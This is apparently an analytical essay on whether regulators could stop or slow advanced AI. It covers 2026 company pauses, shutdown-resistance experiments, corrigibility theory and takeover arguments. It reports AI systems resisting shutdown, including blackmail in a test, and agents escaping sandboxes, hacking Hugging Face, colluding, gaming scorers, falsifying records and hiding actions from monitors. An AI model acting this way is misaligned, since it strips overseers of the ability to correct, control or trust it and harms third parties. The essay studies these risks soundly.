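Companies and one government stopped some AI systems in 2026, but none that much of the economy needed. The nearest case was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone from both but kept its other models available.

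According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension began. Customers could use Fable again the next day.

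The government acted early, when intervening caused little disruption, but it was poorly informed. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it find software flaws. Anthropic says its own tests reproduced the findings with several weaker models. The company has a stake in the dispute, but its account is detailed, and the government's order gave no specifics.

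Nobody has published a total cost. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, but Fable was three days old, so few customers can have depended on it, and those that did could use an older Claude model or a competitor's. The lasting effects were smaller: a new filter that flags harmless coding requests more often, and promises to give the government earlier access to new models. European executives were still alarmed. Fortune (2026) reports that they realised a foreign government could cut off AI built into their daily operations, without warning or appeal.

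The episode also showed that a legal order can work when requests have failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but the company complied with the order within hours. Bove notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to end the dispute. A company might have held out longer if the government had needed it more than it needed the government.

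OpenAI itself ordered pauses after its agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). The company also delayed the release of its model Astra because of its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of this voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that the largest planned training run had restarted on 28 August but some small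 experimental runs were still on hold.

OpenAI speaks of "great cost and delays" but gives no sum. It says its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the models being monitored. Under a new rule for serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in the shutdown example it falls on whoever wants to stop. The company can accept this rule because pausing an experiment delays its research but doesn't ground any planes.

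Another pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models, and ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not say what this pause cost either. Training resumed without internet access, and OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws it found. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported separately that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Neither group had verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

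Anthropic paused parts of its work three times. In April it stopped changing its training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, for about a month, and found problems in over 10 per cent of them. In the summer, after Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, it stopped cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the evaluations and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still paused. The company doesn't say how much the pauses cost, but it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that year.

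The third pause was still in force at the end of November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, until at least January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. In an essay, Amodei writes of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. But in the same essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and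 undesirable".

These companies could stop because they chose to pause work that customers didn't yet rely on. Even so, competition seems to have shortened the pauses.

### Limiting what the system can do

In August 2026, members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Such a law could create a power to stop AI, but wouldn't by itself make using that power less disruptive. Other proposals try to limit the disruption by letting officials block a single dangerous action while everything else keeps running.

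*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the most general case for this approach. Luuk defines control as the set of actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. He writes a system's impact as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three terms represent, in order, what the system achieves through new discoveries, through known procedures, and through access alone. Every term contains C, so the sum equals C × (1 + K + IK), and halving control halves the impact. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the impact by at most half, from 2C to 3C, when the system already has all the relevant knowledge (K = 1).

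This result follows from the formula, so it can't be evidence for the formula. The formula also treats control as fixed, while the usual worry about superintelligence is that it would gain control, for instance by finding a security flaw or persuading an employee. Luuk answers that a well-designed organisation requires several independent approvals, so persuading one person isn't enough. That is sensible design advice, but it doesn't show that intelligence matters less than control.

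Luuk's simulation illustrates why delays might work particularly well against fast systems. Suppose a project takes ordinary researchers 90 days and a superintelligent system 10. If both must also wait 40 days for approvals, they need 130 and 50 days, so the system is only 2.6 times as fast instead of nine. In Luuk's simulated digital setting, approval gates cut a superintelligent agent's advantage over a regular one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. But the simulated agents can't look for a way around the gates, and the model leaves out competition. Luuk says it isn't an empirical model of real AI systems.

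An AI system that runs a power grid could be allowed to adjust output freely within set limits, but need two people with physical keys to disconnect a city. Refusing a request would then cause far less disruption than halting the system for a week. A bank theft offers some evidence that such checks can work. In 2016 hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 false orders to move $951 million out of the account of Bangladesh's central bank. The Fed blocked 30 of them, and another bank queried one because "foundation" was misspelled. The thieves still got away with $81 million. Independent checks stopped most of the theft even though the orders carried valid credentials, but the thieves were human and made a spelling mistake that a superintelligent AI might not make.

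Luuk acknowledges that his measures can't stop an agent that gets past the safeguards before anyone reacts and acts as soon as it has control. He expects this mainly in purely digital settings without a separate physical gate, such as machine-speed money transfers and changes to cloud systems made with valid credentials. An AI that ran much of the economy would do a lot of this kind of work. Delaying every payment would defeat the purpose of the system, so gates are realistic only for rare, large or irreversible actions. A system might still get the same result through many small actions over time.

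He also considers the claim that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find. He concedes that if this is true, limits on control are futile and only alignment is left. But he replies that an agent would still have to find the flaw, get the access to exploit it, and act before the defenders respond, and that all this varies from system to system. OpenAI's experience in September supports both sides. Its test agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. This is worrying because a leading AI company had just spent weeks strengthening those defences. But OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It is an open question whether monitors would be fast enough against a much more capable system.

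Luuk expects companies to oppose his measures, because customers want agents that can do more and every approval takes time. The rules would therefore have to bind all competitors.

### Keeping a replacement ready

A regulator could also limit how much of a function any one system may handle. If four independent AI systems shared the work in the example equally, stopping one for a week would cost about $43 billion, and the threshold would fall from 17 to about 4.3 per cent, even if the other three took over none of its work. To take it all over, each would need enough spare capacity to handle a third more work. The systems would also have to be independent, because if all four used the same underlying model or cloud provider, a single fault could force officials to stop them all. CrowdStrike, for example, supplied airlines that competed with one another.

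Governments find such limits hard to keep in a crisis. Since 1994 American law has barred bank mergers that would give one bank more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits, with an exception for failing banks. That exception allowed JPMorgan Chase, the country's biggest bank and already above the limit, to buy the failing First Republic in 2023. An AI regulator would be tempted to make a similar exception if one of four systems failed and the best of the remaining three could take over within days.

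Tested fallback capacity is the most direct remedy. In the example, it saves about $138 billion during a week-long halt. If such a halt happened once every 20 years, an economy could spend almost $7 billion a year on fallback capacity and break even. That figure leaves out a second benefit, which is that the operator would believe a regulator's threat to switch the system off. Few firms would pay for fallback capacity themselves, because much of the saving goes to others.

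Daily operations don't reveal whether the fallback works, so a regulator could make a payment firm run without its AI in one region for a day and measure how much of the normal volume gets through. If the firm handles 40 per cent instead of the 80 per cent in its plan, the threshold in the example rises from 3.5 per cent to about 10 per cent. The first drills would embarrass firms and cost some customers money, so firms would lobby to replace them with paper exercises.

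Governments may not keep paying for backups either. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio beacons, to save about $190 million over five years. The network could have served as the basis for a backup to satellite navigation, and eight years later Congress passed a law calling for a land-based backup.

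## Would a superintelligent system resist being slowed?

The usual argument for expecting an AI system to resist shutdown starts from the premise that a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve more if it keeps running. The argument doesn't depend on the system being angry or afraid of death.

### Why almost any goal might be enough

Bostrom claimed in 2012 that some goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, an idea now known as instrumental convergence. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are two such goals. People who want to cure malaria and people who want to collect yachts both want money, because it helps with either. Bostrom's claim is a general form of an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

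Suppose a system's goal is to deliver as much freight as possible. The argument that it would resist a regulator needs these premises:

1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to advance its goal most.
2. It will deliver more freight at full speed than if a regulator stops it, slows it or takes away half its chips.
3. It is capable enough to work this out and to find a way of preventing the regulator from acting.
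4. None of its other goals gives it a stronger reason to let the regulator act.

The same reasoning applies outside freight. A system that searched for cancer drugs would also get more done at full speed, and a superintelligent one would presumably understand this. The dispute is therefore mostly about what goals the system has.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have many goals. Staying in operation may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so we can't predict resistance without knowing how the system weighs them. He adds that people who use the argument to predict an existential catastrophe must show that a system would resist even when staying in operation would cause a catastrophe that thwarts many of its own goals. This is a good objection to confident predictions of extinction, but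 it is less reassuring for regulators. They would usually want to slow a system over something much smaller, such as a pattern of risky payments, and continuing those payments might not thwart any of the system's goals.

Another reply is that goals needn't be open-ended. A system that must deliver 500 parcels by Friday loses nothing if its operator switches it off on Saturday. If its goal is only that the parcels arrive, it has no reason to resist being replaced by a better system on Wednesday. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many services with bounded tasks like this. AI also doesn't need a drive to survive. Animals have one because those without it left fewer offspring, and AI systems don't have that history.

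But they do learn from people who have that history. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls current systems "imitation humans" and expects them to pick up our objectives, including staying alive, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. He points to tests in which a model blackmailed the engineer who was going to switch it off. In one such experiment, which Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Russell takes this as proof of a strong survival instinct, but a model could produce the same behaviour by continuing a story the way human writers usually would.

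People who predict resistance have to show that training produces goals that extend beyond the current task and outweigh obedience. Skeptics have to show that developers can keep goals narrow even though customers pay for agents that work on their own for months. This is difficult for a system that runs part of an economy, because work such as operating a payment network has no end point. Some writers propose changing the system's incentives instead, for instance by giving it legal rights that make cooperation worthwhile.

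### When deferring to people pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, describes a system that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The system doesn't know U, the value to people of an action it can take. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person who knows U. That person allows the action if U is positive and switches the system off if U is negative.

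Acting yields E[U], the average of U weighted by the system's probabilities, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which on average is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same holds for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a perfect judge is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the system thinks U could be positive or negative. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −6 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action when it would be harmful.

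Real people make mistakes. If this person errs 30 per cent of the time, she allows a good action only 70 per cent of the time and lets a bad one through 30 per cent of the time. Deferring then yields 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 6 = 3.48. That is less than the 3.6 expected from acting without her, so the system does not defer.

The more the system knows, the fewer mistakes it can afford to tolerate:

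| System's confidence that U is +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest human error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6 | 6.0 | 28.6% |
| 80% | 6.8 | 8.0 | 13.0% |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |

A superintelligent system would probably be more confident in its answers than present systems are, while its overseers would make more mistakes because the questions would be harder. If the system were right about what its overseers value, it would do no harm by ignoring them. But they couldn't easily tell whether its confidence was justified, and they need the off switch for cases where it isn't.

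The game also assumes that the system is trying to do what is valuable to people. A system that only maximizes deliveries gains nothing from letting people veto its actions over other concerns. Asking carries no penalty in the game, but a human check usually takes time. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 2.5, deferring to even a perfect judge yields only 3.5, so the system acts without asking.

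Russell still favours AI that is never completely certain of its goal, according to ERR's *TI pioneer*. But he also thinks agents need a cryptographic stop code that a misbehaving model can't crack, disable or escape by copying itself.

### Why it is hard to build a system that accepts correction

Corrigibility means accepting correction, limits and shutdown without resisting. Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for it in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

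It is hard to design a system that meets these conditions and also pursues a goal capably. Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone presses its shutdown button. It has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If its designers give it 120 units for being shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself or to misbehave until someone does. If they give it exactly 100, it has no reason to interfere either way, but it also has no reason to give up one unit to repair a broken button or build one into its successor.

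The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent with the opposite preference will press it. The most questionable assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

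Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. The dog's preference depends on whether he has asked. An AI system could in principle have such preferences, and Thornley's theorem doesn't rule out producing them through training. However, Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions considerably reduce a system's performance. Competition would discourage companies from adopting them.

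### What happens when people tell current models to stop

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, they told the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs, according to Thorstad.

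The models had instructions to finish the problems, but none saying that shutdown was more important. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

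Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were still ambiguous. In their 2025 reanalysis, they told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said they would wipe the models and replace them with something more capable. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, and it suggests that the models had mainly been trying to finish their work. That is still a problem if a regulator's order is unclear or arrives in the middle of an important task.

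A test on 2026 models dealt with some of that ambiguity. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model what it would do next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They tested seven models from different developers on 50 tasks from each of three sources. They inserted six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

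Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The command-line tasks showed the largest differences between models. On these, Biyani and colleagues also tried requests that the models couldn't check, and planted fake requests in files that the models read during their work:

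| Model | Didn't stop, request could be checked | Didn't stop, no way to check | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that stops for anybody isn't safe in an economy that depends on it, because a criminal could halt a port by hiding a sentence in an invoice. A model that ignores suspicious requests to stop is harder to sabotage but also harder to regulate. A signature lets a model distinguish a regulator's request from a criminal's, which seems to be why Fable 5 did well when it had one.

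The signature didn't prevent every failure. In the sessions with developers, 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, it wrote that it should "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations may not reveal why a model carried on. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which describes a similar test, cautions that choosing to keep running doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

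If even 1.4 per cent of 100,000 agents carried on after an operator told them to stop, 1,400 would still be working. But in these tests the model is told to stop itself, while an operator can also end the program that runs it. A system that fails to stop is much more dangerous if it can interfere with the computers it runs on, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Several models took part with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

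OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack and gained access to Hugging Face's servers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active in the group joined quickly, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

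The agents' likely motive was to score well on their tasks. Many had mistakenly been given impossible ones, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring software. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had earlier said they were looking for answers to the test, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

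METR saw some agents risk failing their own tasks, and sometimes crash, to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit a simple drive to survive. Such agents may be harder to regulate than selfish ones, because the rest can continue a project after a few are stopped. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

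The attack faded on 12 July after many agents' runs ended, including those of its main coordinators. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. Ending the runs therefore worked against this attack, but the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued for longer, and METR didn't investigate it.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

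One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a "major warning shot". A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and hiding information helped. This may well be right, but it isn't reassuring, because according to the instrumental convergence argument, ordinary goals can lead to harmful behaviour in a capable system that pursues them hard enough. However, METR didn't examine whether the agents would have done anything worse, and nothing in its findings shows them resisting an attempt to shut them down.

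### Christiano's case that a shutdown could fail

Paul Christiano discussed what a more capable system might do in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military.

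One expert thinks superintelligent systems could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. His political argument matters most for a regulator. He expects that a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government closed data centres by force, an ordinary person couldn't tell whether it was stopping a dangerous AI or abusing its power. Some would side against the government, which wouldn't be foolish, since governments do abuse emergency powers.

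Christiano also doubts that people would act in time. Models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so good test results prove less than they seem to. AI might go from having moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. And a country that stopped using AI would be at risk from countries that kept using it, as he argues in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He therefore wants companies to slow down now and build the means to slow down again later.

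Christiano says his estimates are uncertain because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events from which to calculate the risk of an AI takeover. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he expects some precautions. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the chance of superintelligence in that time is perhaps one in three if development doesn't slow.

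The best reply to Christiano is that his scenario requires much more than anyone has observed. He says the Hugging Face attack resembled a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Those are very large exceptions. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he also describes the harm from such incidents so far as "very small-scale". If resistance develops gradually, developers may be able to correct it while it is still easy to contain. Christiano answers that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Developers could then mistake a failure to detect the problem for a fix.

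In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan replies that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so a market with many participants will prevent any one AI from taking control of the future. Having to pay for compute is a real obstacle to a system that needs a lot of it for years. It is much less of an obstacle in the short run, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on compute that OpenAI was paying for, and also used a customer's hacked account at another provider. Narayanan's argument falls far short of supporting his claim that the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero".

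### When people resist on the system's behalf

A regulator could face fierce resistance even if the AI system itself would stop immediately. The system's owner may refuse, sue, lobby or move the work abroad. Governments may resist too, especially if they believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with this belief usually assume that the operators of a superintelligent system will be able to control it.

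Legal and practical obstacles could also delay a shutdown, even if the AI system didn't resist. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials have no quick, lawful way to cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. If companies didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would also have to find the right computers, and in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

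Where an order to stop the system fails can help show a regulator who is resisting. If the company's engineers never send the stop command, the owner is resisting, and fines or prosecution may help. If they send it and the system keeps running, either there is a technical fault or the system is resisting, and punishing the company won't stop it. It may be hard to tell the owner's resistance from the system's when the company uses the system to write its legal arguments and plan its lobbying, as it probably would.

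Users can defend a system without encouragement from it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some had grown attached to the model, which had a reputation for flattering users. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o did nothing to prevent its withdrawal.

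## Could people judge a superintelligent system's decisions?

Even if regulators know that an AI system will stop when ordered to, they still have to judge whether its decisions are good enough to let it continue. If a system moves a country's freight away from one port, an official may not know whether the change was a clever precaution, a mistake or a way to benefit the system's owner.

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of experts. Theories of government, he says, assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so that citizens can follow a ruler's reasons, notice abuses and assess results. He calls this assumption cognitive comparability. Nobody had to state it while every ruler was human.

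His test case is an AI system with official authority over a limited domain, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People can override it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job. A privately owned system that runs freight or payments has no such mandate, but people are also subject to its decisions, and its regulators would have the same trouble judging them.

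### Six tests for an AI that governs

Rost draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any of them.

| Test | Question | Problem with a superintelligent system | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens recognise its power as rightful? | They can't follow its reasons | Structural, needs new political theory |
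| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Overseers can't evaluate the explanations | Technical progress might fix it |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Nobody can yet guarantee this in a system able to resist | Technical progress might fix it, but this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Its superior ability gives it power they can't control | Structural, needs new political theory |
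| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | People keep giving it more to decide | Structural, better institutions might fix it |
| Resilience | Can everything else cope if it fails? | Too much depends on one system | Structural, better institutions might fix it |

Legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience all fail structurally. Their failures come from the gap in ability and would occur under any design that fits his test case.

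The subsidiarity failure can happen with people's consent. Legislatures may see that the system manages electricity well and vote to let it manage water too. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because its actions worked. Rost suggests written limits that an independent body enforces, but such limits are often weak even between human institutions. In 2012, for example, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on strikes overstepped the EU's role. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because member governments didn't support it. The rules allowed the Commission to proceed despite the objections.

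For resilience, he suggests several AI systems that check one another, which would work only if they made different mistakes.

### Hidden reasons and reasons nobody can follow

Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people can't see, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people can see in full but no human mind can follow.

American courts use an opaque program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his COMPAS score and the program's source code was secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016 because the judge had relied almost entirely on other facts. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) explains that the court didn't order the company behind COMPAS to disclose the code, but did require that judges be warned about the tool's limitations.

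A person could probably have understood nearly everything in COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had only a few facts about each defendant. A formula that used just age and the number of previous convictions did about as well. The developer kept the program secret for business reasons, so disclosure would have solved most of the problem, but the court required only a warning.

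People might not understand a superintelligent system even after full disclosure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes proprietary opacity, where a company withholds information, from complexity opacity, where the calculations are too intricate for most people, and often experts, to follow. The article treats both as defects of legitimacy because people can't tell whether a decision about them is justified. Rost is less worried about opacity because better tools for interpreting AI might cure it. He concedes that if a superintelligent system's reasoning were merely opaque, the legitimacy failure would become a technical problem.

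He expects the system's decisions to be incomprehensible, though, because a system limited to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth using. But people can often follow ideas they would never have had. Most students who understand Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes could not have invented it. A system could therefore be much better than people at finding solutions and still explain many of them.

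Officials can also judge some decisions without a full explanation. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated repayment demands to people on welfare. It estimated their fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Once people knew this rule, they could see that the government had no right to use it. Similarly, an inspector who does not understand how a system reaches its decisions may still be able to show that it treats identical loan applicants differently.

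### How a parliament supervises a central bank

Rost uses central banking to show how people can supervise experts who know more than they do. Politicians know much less about monetary policy than the central bankers they oversee, but they can compare inflation with the bank's target, question its officials, and replace them when their terms end.

American consumer prices rose 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022, while the Federal Reserve aims for about 2 per cent on a slightly different measure. Members of Congress didn't need to understand the Fed's models to see that it had missed its target. They could also question its chair with help from economists on their own staff. These two checks are fairly independent, since a central bank governor who evades questions can still lose the job over bad results.

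If a superintelligent system set interest rates, overseers would see the inflation figure but might not know whether 4 per cent inflation after an oil shock was a blunder or the best achievable result. Economists already disagree about how much of the 2022 inflation was the Fed's fault, and a superintelligent system's decisions would be even harder to judge. The system could also influence the figure itself, for example by steering price rises toward goods that the official index barely covers.

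Questioning the system would also help less, because the committee couldn't tell whether even a clear and convincing explanation gave the real reason for the decision. Operators replace AI models all the time, so Rost overstates the problem by saying that replacing officials has no equivalent when the agent isn't a person. Choosing the replacement is harder, because overseers who can't evaluate the old model's decisions can't easily tell whether the new one is better.

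### When every check needs the same skill

All three checks have weakened for the same reason. Rost calls this correlated failure, and it matters more than the weakening of any single check.

Suppose each of three checks misses 10 per cent of serious errors. If the checks fail independently, only 0.1 per cent of serious errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But if all three rely on an ability that the overseers lack, they may miss the same 10 per cent. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence would then underestimate the number of undetected errors by a factor of 100.

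This matters even when the checks overlap only partly. In the table, some errors are too subtle for any check to catch, and whether a check catches any other error is random. Each check still misses 10 per cent of errors overall.

| Errors too subtle for every check | Errors that all three checks miss | Errors that all six checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
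| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Once some errors are too subtle for anyone to notice, adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. The regulator needs a different kind of check, such as a physical measurement or a comparison with another region.

Nobody can measure this for the overseers of a superintelligence, but researchers have measured it for panels of AI models that grade answers. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. To work out how many independent judges a panel is worth, he used a standard formula, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

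effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent judges of similar accuracy.

These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous. But other studies have also found that models make similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that the errors of judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Several AI systems that check one another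 may therefore provide less protection than their number suggests.

### What would give the system authority?

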